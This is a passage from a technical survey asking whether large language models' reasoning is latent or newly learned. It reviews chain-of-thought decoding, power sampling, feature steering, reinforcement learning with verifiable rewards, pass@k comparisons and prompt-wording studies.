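Changing the decoding rule brought the base PaLM-2 Large model within five points of the instruction-tuned version, which scored 67.8% on GSM8K. Ordinary sampling helped much less. Voting over ten samples raised the base Mistral model's score only from 9.9% to 12.9%, because most samples still began with a direct answer, even though the model could write useful steps after a bare question.

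On GSM8K, the trigger phrase did better than chain-of-thought decoding with PaLM-2 Large, where it scored 75.1%, and worse with Mistral, where it scored 17.5%. The phrase may make good steps more likely throughout a response, whereas chain-of-thought decoding changes only how the response begins. Combining the two, with votes weighted by margin, scored 87.0% with PaLM-2 Large and 48.4% with Mistral.

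The method was less successful on artificial tasks. PaLM-2 Large improved from 70% to 94% at tracking a coin through two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four, which is close to guessing. Its score on the longest arithmetic expressions rose from 0% to 16%. The model wrote steps for these problems, but it lost track of the coin or calculated from left to right, ignoring the order of operations. Wang and Zhou report that correct chains became hard to find once a problem needed three or more steps. They conclude that worked examples mostly teach the model how to solve tasks like these, while prompts for school mathematics mostly bring out reasoning it could already produce. However, the method tried only ten responses, varying only how they started, so it could have missed correct chains.

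### Sampling whole answers

A model's probabilities can also help it choose between chains of thought. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) used a method they call power sampling, which samples whole answers in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the model's probability for the complete text x. They mostly used α = 4, so an answer twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable.

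Lowering the temperature also favours probable text, but it does so one token at a time. To see the difference, write f for everything that might follow a candidate token v. The two methods give v these weights:

$$w_{\text{power}}(v) = \sum_f p(v, f)^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad w_{\text{temp}}(v) = \Big(\sum_f p(v, f)\Big)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first has one possible continuation, which gives an answer with a probability of 0.4. The second has two, each giving an answer with a probability of 0.3. Low-temperature sampling weights the beginnings by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so it picks the second 84% of the time. Power sampling weights them by 0.4⁴ and 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so it picks the first 61% of the time, because that beginning leads to the single most probable answer. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a promising first step may lead only to many mediocre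 continuations.

Calculating these weights would require listing every possible answer, which is impossible, so the method uses a standard approximation, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the two versions. If the new version's p(x)^α is high enough, after correcting for how likely the model was to propose each version, the software always keeps it. Otherwise, the software keeps it only some of the time. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block.

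Karan and Du compared the results with ordinary sampling, a low temperature, and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which they applied to the same models using mathematics problems. These are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
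| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Without any training, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH500 for both Qwen models. But a low temperature alone produced 63% to 77% of the gain on that benchmark, so weighing whole answers contributed much less than the comparison with GRPO suggests. Power sampling also beat GRPO on Phi, but this means little because GRPO training barely improved that model's mathematics and damaged its coding. Phi is also an instruction-tuned model, not a base model.

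Wang and Zhou had found overall probability a poor guide because they had to choose between short answers and long chains, and probability favoured the short ones. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a bare "60" can easily be more probable than a hundred-token solution. Favouring probable text worked for Karan and Du because the MATH500 prompts they print include the words "Please reason step by step", so their method was mostly choosing between chains. Their results therefore show that the models could write better chains than they usually did, but not that sampling can replace the request for steps.

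Power sampling also takes much more computation than ordinary sampling. With N attempts per block, blocks of B tokens and an answer of T tokens, the model generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as usual. For Karan and Du's average MATH500 answer, this ratio is 10 × 679 / (4 × 192), or 8.84, and for an answer ten times as long it would be 88. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, trace the wasted computation to choosing positions at random, since the sharpened probabilities differ from the model's own mainly at a few points where it is uncertain. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a different sampler that targets the same distribution and runs 7 to 40 times faster, with equal or better accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons.

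*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling independently and found smaller benefits. It compared the method with sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already favours probable tokens. Power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH500 for three base models. Given eight attempts at each problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. Power sampling solved only two problems that ordinary sampling did not. It mainly made the model more reliable on problems that it could already solve some of the time.

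Power sampling gave no consistent improvement on harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, perhaps because repetitive text is easy to predict and so has a high probability. The method can work only where the model's more probable chains of reasoning also tend to be correct.

### Turning on the steps from inside

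Steering changes the model's activations and leaves the decoding rule alone. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026; not the He and colleagues who studied the shuffling task) looked for activations that start a chain of thought. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection.

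They ran 1,000 GSM8K training questions through each model twice, once with a prompt that asked for steps and once with a prompt that asked for only the answer. They listed the features whose average activity at the first generated token differed most between the two prompts. They then raised the activity of each feature separately under the answer-only prompt and kept the features that reliably helped.

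In the final tests, He and colleagues raised the chosen features only while the model produced its first token. They used one feature in each Llama model, five in each Qwen model and ten in each Gemma model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on a BIG-Bench Hard logic task that requires working out the order of three objects. Each cell gives the scores for the direct prompt, the same prompt with steering, and the chain-of-thought prompt.

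| Model | GSM8K | Ordering three objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 / 73.3 / 79.3 | 50.8 / 61.6 / 77.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 / 88.8 / 96.1 | 94.0 / 93.6 / 100 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 / 60.6 / 59.7 | 39.6 / 66.4 / 82.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 / 60.0 / 61.1 | 83.2 / 88.4 / 98.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 / 74.0 / 78.1 | 59.6 / 65.6 / 50.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 / 70.9 / 92.7 | 86.4 / 95.6 / 95.2 |

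Steering came within eight points of chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K in five of the six models, even though the prompt included an instruction not to explain. Gemma-3-12B was 22 points behind, and on the logic task steering closed less of the gap for most models.

Steering matched chain-of-thought prompting on the Qwen models, but this may also overstate how well steering works. Qwen3-4B's chains of thought on GPQA averaged 510 tokens and hardly varied in length, which suggests that a limit of about 512 tokens cut most of them off. Its chain-of-thought score on GSM8K, 61.1%, seems low for the same reason. All six models did worse on GPQA with a chain of thought than with a direct answer, but another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, wrote more than 3,500 tokens per question and improved from 34.3% to 42.9%. On GSM8K, that model scored 36.8% with the direct prompt, 74.8% with steering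 and 77.4% with a chain of thought, so steering's main effect doesn't seem to depend on a short token limit.

He and colleagues ran several controls:

- **An average direction.** Instead of picking out features, they added the average difference in activations between the two prompts. This worked almost as well in Llama-3.1-8B (68.4% on GSM8K) but raised Gemma-3-4B only to 16.2% and had no real effect on Qwen3-4B.
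- **Step-like wording.** They asked Llama-3.1-8B to restate problems using words such as "First" and "Next" without doing any reasoning. The feature was less active than with the direct prompt, whereas prompts such as "Think carefully before answering" made it more active.
- **Suppression.** They reduced the effect of 25 features while Qwen3-4B wrote a chain of thought. Its GSM8K score fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, though its responses stayed about as long.

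The suppression result needs a comparison with 25 unrelated features because a strong enough disturbance could ruin any calculation. The other two controls make it unlikely that the features respond only to the wording of one prompt or to step-like phrases. Even so, the Llama feature is a poor measure of reasoning. Its activity correlated only weakly (0.14) with whether the prompt asked for steps, and hardly at all with whether the answer was correct.

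*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives another reason for caution about features found by comparing two kinds of text. It tests whether such features activate when a few words associated with them are inserted into text that contains no reasoning, and finds none that meets its criteria for genuine reasoning. But a feature can start reasoning without carrying it out. In one of He and colleagues' examples, steering changed Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first tokens from ones such as "$" and "16" to "Let". Raising the feature's activation at a later token had much less effect.

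This closely resembles Wang and Zhou's method, in which a different first token led to a chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues tried the simplest version of the idea by making Qwen3-4B-Base begin every AIME solution with "Alright". This raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, although the word is unrelated to mathematics and doesn't ask for steps.

Asking for steps therefore seems to be one of several ways to trigger the same behaviour. A different first token, a change to a few features or a sentence in the prompt can each turn a direct answer into a worked solution. All of these methods rely on the text the model then writes, so they support the written-step reading of latent capability but don't show what the model can do in one pass. They also can't make the steps correct, as the coin flips showed.

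### How much comes from outside?

A method can bring in outside information even without a special prompt. Chain-of-thought decoding brings in very little. It selects answers using a margin computed from the model's own probabilities, although Wang and Zhou preferred that rule after seeing how several alternatives performed. The steering method of He et al. brings in more, because they used a chain-of-thought prompt to help find the features and tuned the steering on questions with known answers. But they made the same change for every question, so it can't contain instructions for solving any particular one.

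The issue is more serious when a second model intervenes throughout the solution. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) combined base models with reasoning models trained from them. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 types, and had a language model label the types. For each type, they trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that, when added to the base model's activations, made it more likely to choose the reasoning model's next token.

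The base model then wrote the solution while the reasoning model processed the same text. Where their top predictions for the next token differed, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. For the four pairs whose reasoning model was trained only with reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the gap between the two models' scores while steering only 5 to 12% of tokens. For example, Qwen2.5-32B's score on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for its trained counterpart. For four models trained to imitate another model's solutions, steering recovered an average of only 11% of the gap.

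Venhoff and colleagues used two of the reinforcement learning pairs, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, to test which parts of the method mattered. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap in both pairs.

| Change to the method | Gap recovered, 1.5B and 32B pairs |
| --- | --- |
| A random type of sentence at each point | 20 to 28% |
| Steering at random positions | −8% and 28% |
| Random directions in place of the trained vectors | −28% and −13% |
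| Random directions and random types | −8% and −1% |

These controls show that the improvement didn't come from disturbing the base model arbitrarily. They leave open whether the base model could have solved the problems alone, because the reasoning model still determined when to intervene and which vector to use, and the vectors had been trained with its tokens as the target.

The steering vectors could in principle carry enough information to produce correct answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that they are too few and too rarely used. In a 600-token solution with 10% of its tokens steered, choosing among 15 vectors 60 times could convey about 230 bits, far more than a numerical answer requires. A better reason to doubt that the vectors supply the answers is that each one represents a general kind of step, such as checking a result, and so is unlikely to spell out a particular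 solution. The reasoning model may still improve the timing of those checks.

Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of contribution more directly by letting a trained model supply some of the tokens. Qwen3-4B-Base generated the AIME solutions, except where its most probable next token differed from that of its trained counterpart. At those positions, about 4% of the total, the software used the trained model's token. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. As a control, they kept the opening "Alright" but used the base model's most probable token at the later points of disagreement. Accuracy was then only 14.7%, so most of the improvement beyond the opening word depended on tokens that the base model would not have chosen by itself.

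## Whether training for reasoning adds a skill or brings one out

Reasoning models usually score far above the base models they came from. Their extra training may have taught them to solve problems that the base models couldn't, or it may have made them more likely to write solutions that the base models could already write but seldom did.

### Learning from marked answers

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It needs a set of problems and a program that can mark the final answers, either by comparing them with known solutions or, for code, by running tests. With GRPO, the algorithm that most of these studies use, each round has four steps:

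1. The model samples several solutions to the same problem.
2. The program gives a solution 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for that problem.
4. It changes the weights to make above-average solutions more probable and below-average ones less probable.

The size of the change depends on each solution's "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

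Here rᵢ is the reward for solution i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call this an outcome-level reward, because it arrives only at the end of the response. Nobody shows the model a solution or marks its steps, so it can learn only from its own attempts. This is why the method's results are evidence about latent capability. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct solution. If it never solves the problem, it gets no reward to learn from. Success on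 easier problems may still change how the model approaches harder ones, and much of the dispute is about how large that effect can be.

### Counting attempts

To find out whether a model could already solve a problem, researchers let it try many times and calculate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

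$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98⁶⁴). A benchmark that allows one attempt per problem would nearly always record a failure.

In practice p is unknown. The standard estimator, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 to evaluate Codex, starts from n samples, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones:

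$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, there are 120 ways to choose three, and 56 of those contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is about 53%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the first formula would give 49%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. Researchers then average the pass@k estimates over all problems in a benchmark.

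### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. Both versions got the same prompt, without solved examples. With one attempt per problem, the RLVR-trained models did better than the base models, in some comparisons by nearly 30%. With more attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR-trained version within 128 attempts.

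Training can raise accuracy on a single attempt while lowering pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on any one attempt, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%. Over 256 attempts, though, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only one. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern develop during training, as accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

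They also measured how much probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. These solutions resembled the ones the base model was most likely to produce, which suggests that the base model could have written them. This check covered only two problems, so the pass@k curves are the main evidence.

A comparison with distillation makes those curves more convincing. In distillation, a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. The test can therefore detect new problem-solving ability, and it didn't detect any in the models trained with RLVR.

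RLVR also left much of the base model's ability unused, so if it is a method of elicitation, it is an incomplete one. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms on a set of competition problems, and with each one the trained model's accuracy on one attempt stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

### Lucky guesses, short runs and narrow tests

A correct final answer doesn't prove that a model solved the problem, and a lucky guess becomes more likely with more attempts. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 256 attempts.

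Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the chains of thought for the hardest problems each model had solved, where its accuracy was above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had at least one for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge. The samples are small, but the coding results support these findings, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

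Another objection is that the training runs were too short. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can. According to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), prolonged training let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. Extending an ordinary run may not be enough, since pass@256 fell as Yue and colleagues' own training went on. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) attributes the conflicting findings to primacy bias, a tendency for what a model learns early in training to constrain what it learns later.

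The starting model and the task also matter. Yue and colleagues used true base models only for their mathematics tests. For coding and pictures, they used models that had received further training, including one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which RL applied directly to pretraining checkpoints raised pass@k at large k, whereas supervised training followed by RL mostly made existing solutions more likely. School and competition mathematics is also common in training text, so base models have had many chances to learn complete solutions. Reasoning training can add more when a model knows the separate operations but has never combined them.

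### Combining skills that a model already has

Yuan and colleagues (2025) deliberately created that situation. According to Qu, they taught a model two functions, f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). After RL, the model could combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple explanation for such results, which is that practice on single steps could make long problems solvable even if the model never practised a long one. Because errors compound, raising a model's accuracy on each step of a five-step problem from 30% to 70% raises its chance of solving the whole problem from 0.24% to 17%.

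Their tasks used unfamiliar rules for combining symbols. In one, letters stand for numbers from A = 0 to Z = 25, and the model adds two groups of letters position by position, starting again at A after Z, so ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on 12,800 single operations and tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% were solved at least one time in eight after training. The average success rate on these newly solved problems was about 60%.

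Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they hold that a model lacks a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling. But 128 attempts aren't exhaustive. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt, the figure in their own example, would fail all 128 about 73% of the time, but would have a 92% chance of at least one success in 1,024. By Yue and colleagues' standard, that model could already solve the problem. The experiment is good evidence that practice on single steps can make longer solutions reliable, but weaker evidence that the model couldn't produce those solutions before.

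The Llama and Gemma models also became noticeably worse at some operations they had already mastered. The algorithm maximizes the average reward, so a few skills can get worse if the others improve enough. This would also help explain why pass@k falls at large k.

Qu shows that knowing every step isn't always enough. Here, one operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Applying both in turn to 47210 gives 72104 and then 02104. Small models learned each operation almost perfectly, then went through the same RL on problems that combined them. The table shows the percentage solved before and after RL, averaged over three runs.

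| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@64 | Gemma-3-1B, pass@1 | Gemma-3-1B, pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each operation separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 63.3 → 99.1 |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 98.7 → 99.8 |

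Without combined examples, Qwen learned nothing from RL because it never produced a correct solution to reward. Gemma seemed equally unable to solve the test problems, but according to the training logs it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for it to start learning. Where the model could already solve some problems, pass@64 rose along with pass@1, so training did more than make it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

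### Shortcuts that training builds

The strongest evidence for new strategies comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, who pretrained a small transformer themselves and so knew exactly what it had been trained on. It learned rules for rewriting strings of letters, one rule at a time. For example, if a rule turns b into dff, the model can also shorten dff to b. In the RL stage, it had to reduce a long string to a single letter and was rewarded only for a well-formed solution ending in the right letter.

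The model could write at most 256 tokens. On the harder problems, even the shortest solution that applied one rule at a time was too long, so the model needed shortcuts. One valid shortcut rewrites bae directly as a, combining the steps ae → c and bc → a. The researchers could check every step the model wrote and classify it as an original rule, a valid shortcut or an error.

The test had five levels of difficulty, with 16 problems at each. Within 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved ten problems at the easiest level, three at the second, one at the third and none at the two hardest. After RL, it solved problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts. During RL, the model first got better at applying the original rules, then began to combine them, and increasingly reused shortcuts it had found earlier.

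Another version of the model, trained only on its own successful solutions, improved faster at first but soon levelled off, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts. A solution can end in the right letter despite an invalid step, and this kind of training teaches the model to copy the whole solution, including the mistake. GRPO also trains on failed solutions, so it discourages steps that appear more often in them than in successful ones.

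The token limit complicates the claim that the pretrained model couldn't solve the hard problems, because with more tokens it might have solved some of them one rule at a time. But the limit doesn't explain every failure. Even at the easiest level, where such a solution would fit, the model failed to solve six of the 16 problems in 1,024 attempts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar behaviour in a much larger model, Qwen3-4B, when it simplified logical circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless tokens and taught the model to remove one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the token limit, but few of the longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at the four harder levels within 16 attempts, and every success used a valid shortcut.

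One shortcut replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, which is valid because "Y xor Y" is always false. Qwen3-4B applied it correctly in seven of nine test circuits, although its RL training had never demonstrated or required it. Memorizing rewarded strings would not easily explain this. However, Qwen3-4B had probably been trained on the rule in ordinary Boolean algebra, so RL may have helped it recognize a familiar fact in an unfamiliar notation. The small transformer provides cleaner evidence of a new strategy because its pretraining data contained only single-rule steps.

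### Newly solved problems in real mathematics

Artificial tasks show what RL can do, but the training of actual reasoning models might work differently. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before RL and right afterwards. They gave the original model 64 attempts at each:

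| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems solved (%) | 23.5 | 60 | 78 | 91 | 97 | 100 |

The original model could solve all 29 problems. It got them right on nearly a quarter of single attempts, far too often for lucky guessing. It had seemed to lack the skill under greedy decoding because it succeeded only some of the time. Since it already succeeded this often, results on these problems can't show what RL does when a model almost never succeeds.

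Much of the early improvement in a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had little to do with reasoning. The program gave a reward only if the answer was correct and appeared inside a special marker. Du and colleagues therefore scored the responses a second time, ignoring the marker. After one run of RL on GSM8K, accuracy rose by 23 points when the marker was required but only 5 points when it was ignored. In one example, the model got the right answer, 7, both before and after training, but only the trained version put it inside the marker.

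Longer training seemed to add something more. Over another 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy under the lenient rule rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The plateau came from a schedule that gradually shrank the updates, not from a limit on what the model could learn. Other studies that stop when the curve flattens may also be mistaking a plateau for a limit.

Chance could account for part of the 11-point gain if the longer run used a test about as large as the paper's steering tests, where a score of 33% has a 95% interval from about 26% to 42%. The results for the 29 problems and for longer training also come from different models, so they don't show whether the extra training let a model solve any problem that the original model couldn't have solved in 64 attempts.

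Du and colleagues also compared RL with simply adding a few solved examples to the prompt. On GSM8K, the examples raised the untrained model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% it reached after RL without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RL. Prompting therefore produced nearly all of the gain from RL on GSM8K, but only about a third of it on MATH-500.

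*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also favours elicitation. It examines the model's internal activations and concludes that RLVR changes the distribution of the model's outputs rather than its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Zhang and colleagues, who let a trained model supply about 4% of a base model's tokens, also drew hundreds of samples for each of 120 harder problems from the AIME. With one attempt per problem, the trained version of Qwen3-4B solved 19.8% and its base model solved 10.3%. With 128 attempts, the trained version still led, 57.1% to 52.5%, but with 256 it solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%.

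This appears to confirm Yue and colleagues' result, but lucky guesses could have helped the base model at the end. It had failed 47.5% of the problems after 128 attempts. Another 128 random guesses per problem would get about 12% of those right, adding nearly 6 points to its score, compared with the actual increase of 9. This comparison is rough because real wrong answers aren't random. Still, it is hard to tell how many of the last problems the base model really solved without checking its chains of thought.

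The combined model solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, 6 points more than the trained model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was similar, but the 95% interval for that lead just included zero. Choosing whole responses at random from the two models, mostly from the trained one, gave only 61.5%.

One likely reason is that RL had made the trained model's responses much more alike. Sixteen of them had an average of 3.2 different openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model and 9.7 for the combination. A model that keeps trying the same approach gains little from extra attempts, even if its individual decisions have improved, so its pass@256 can understate what it learned. This may not fully explain Yue and colleagues' results, because their trained model still fell behind after they raised its temperature to restore its randomness. Zhang and colleagues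 note that their own results don't prove that RL created reasoning the base model could never produce.

### A thousand examples and meaningless rewards

If a very weak training signal can produce strong reasoning, most of the skill was probably there already. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues turned a Qwen model into a strong reasoning model by fine-tuning it on about a thousand problems with long worked solutions. A thousand problems seems far too few to teach mathematics from scratch.

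However, the number of examples is a poor measure of how much a model learns from them. A thousand solutions of a few thousand tokens each contain millions of tokens, and here a stronger reasoning model wrote them. The distillation result shows that imitating a stronger model can add new ability. Donoway and colleagues' measure would be more informative because it measures how poorly the model predicts the solutions as it learns.

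In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave models an even less informative signal, rewards unrelated to whether their answers were correct, and the accuracy of some models still rose. Such rewards can't teach a model which solutions are right. Du and colleagues describe the training as bringing out tendencies that the model acquired in pretraining.

That explanation is plausible, but some of the rise may come from how the models present their answers, as happened with the answer marker. A model may also have seen some test problems before, in which case the training could be bringing out memorized answers.

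A more general objection is that pretraining text already contains a great deal of step-by-step reasoning, and some developers add many worked solutions to it. A model that becomes good at reasoning after a thousand examples may have learned from millions of similar ones earlier, in which case the thousand were only a small part of the training that produced the skill.

### What pretraining has to supply

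Several experiments have changed the pretraining data to see how it affects RL. Qu describes *Echo Chamber* (2025), in which Rosie Zhao and colleagues pretrained models on different mixtures of text. RL mostly concentrated the models' output on patterns from that text, so the same RL produced different behaviour depending on the mixture. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) studied habits such as checking a result, going back after a mistake and setting intermediate goals. Models that lacked these habits improved less under RL, and further pretraining on text rich in them made later RL much more effective.

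The order of the steps in the text also matters. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often one shortening step followed another in their rewriting model's training data. When the data contained longer runs of these steps, RL found valid shortcuts earlier and more often. Data with about the same number of shortening steps, but in shorter runs, didn't have this effect. The model needed examples of procedures as well as of the separate operations that make them up.

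The two camps largely agree that RL builds on what pretraining supplies, that it can make a rare success reliable, and that it can't reward a solution the model never produces. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gets around this last limit by adding a teacher. It uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, has the teacher guide the model on those, and then uses RL to consolidate what the model has learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rise, but part of the new ability presumably comes from the teacher, as it does in distillation.

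The remaining disagreement is partly about words. A model that knows each step but completes the whole solution only once in a thousand attempts has a latent capability by Yue and colleagues' standard and lacks the capability by Wang and colleagues'. The disagreement is also about how often training large reasoning models builds new procedures like the rewriting shortcuts, a factual question that small experiments can't settle. Qu argues that the answer depends on the model and the task, and proposes measuring two things before training: how often the model produces complete solutions, and how well it performs each step when told which step to take.

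The second measurement can also mislead. In one of Qu's tests, three small models were trained on the digit-adding operation only within 300 combined examples. They got the operation right at most 1% of the time when tested on it alone, but sometimes used it correctly within a complete solution. RL raised their accuracy on the combined problems from below 1% to between 17% and 40%.

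## What a single prompt can and cannot show

A score depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model, so the results of 2022 might have looked different with other words. Kojima and colleagues checked this by starting text-davinci-002's answers to the 600 MultiArith problems with 16 different phrases:

| Phrase | Type | Correct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let's think step by step. | Encourages reasoning | 78.7 |
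| First, | Encourages reasoning | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | Encourages reasoning | 74.5 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | Encourages reasoning | 72.2 |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | Encourages reasoning | 70.8 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | Encourages reasoning | 70.3 |
| Let's think | Encourages reasoning | 57.5 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | Encourages reasoning | 55.7 |
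| The answer is after the proof. | Encourages reasoning | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | Misleading | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | Misleading | 18.7 |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | Misleading | 16.7 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | Misleading | 9.3 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | Irrelevant | 17.5 |
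| Abrakadabra! | Irrelevant | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | Irrelevant | 13.1 |

All nine phrases that encourage reasoning did much better than direct answering, which scored 17.7%. They averaged 67%, so the benefit doesn't depend on one particular phrase, but its size does vary with the wording. A researcher who had tried only "Let's think" would have reported a gain of 40 points instead of 61.

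The prompt "First," works even though it contains no instruction. It only makes a list of steps the natural continuation, much as a different first token did in Wang and Zhou's decoding experiments. The 18.7% score after "reach an incorrect answer" may be low because the model followed that instruction, in which case the score isn't evidence of how well the model does arithmetic.

Kojima and colleagues tested the misleading and irrelevant phrases in August 2022, about three months after the other phrases. OpenAI could have changed its service in between, but a large change seems unlikely because accuracy with the restaurant remark was almost exactly the same as accuracy with direct answering in the spring.

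"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" (2022) left open how to find better phrases automatically. Two later methods, APE (2022) and OPRO (2023), have a language model write candidate prompts, test them on sample problems and keep the ones that score best. Both found phrases that beat "Let's think step by step", so prompts of this kind can do better than the best score in the table.

### The phrase that asks for the answer

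Direct answering also needs a phrase, and for their main results Kojima and colleagues used one that fitted the type of answer, such as "The answer (Yes or No) is". They then repeated the tests with plain phrases, using "The answer is" for direct answering and "Therefore, the answer is" after a chain of thought. The table shows how the scores changed, then gives the gain from a chain of thought, first with the fitted phrases and then with whichever phrase worked better for each method.

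| Dataset | Direct, fitted → plain | Chain of thought, fitted → plain | Gain, fitted phrases | Gain, better phrase for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiArith | 17.7 → 22.7 | 78.7 → 79.3 | +61.0 | +56.6 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 → 12.5 | 40.7 → 40.5 | +30.3 | +28.2 |
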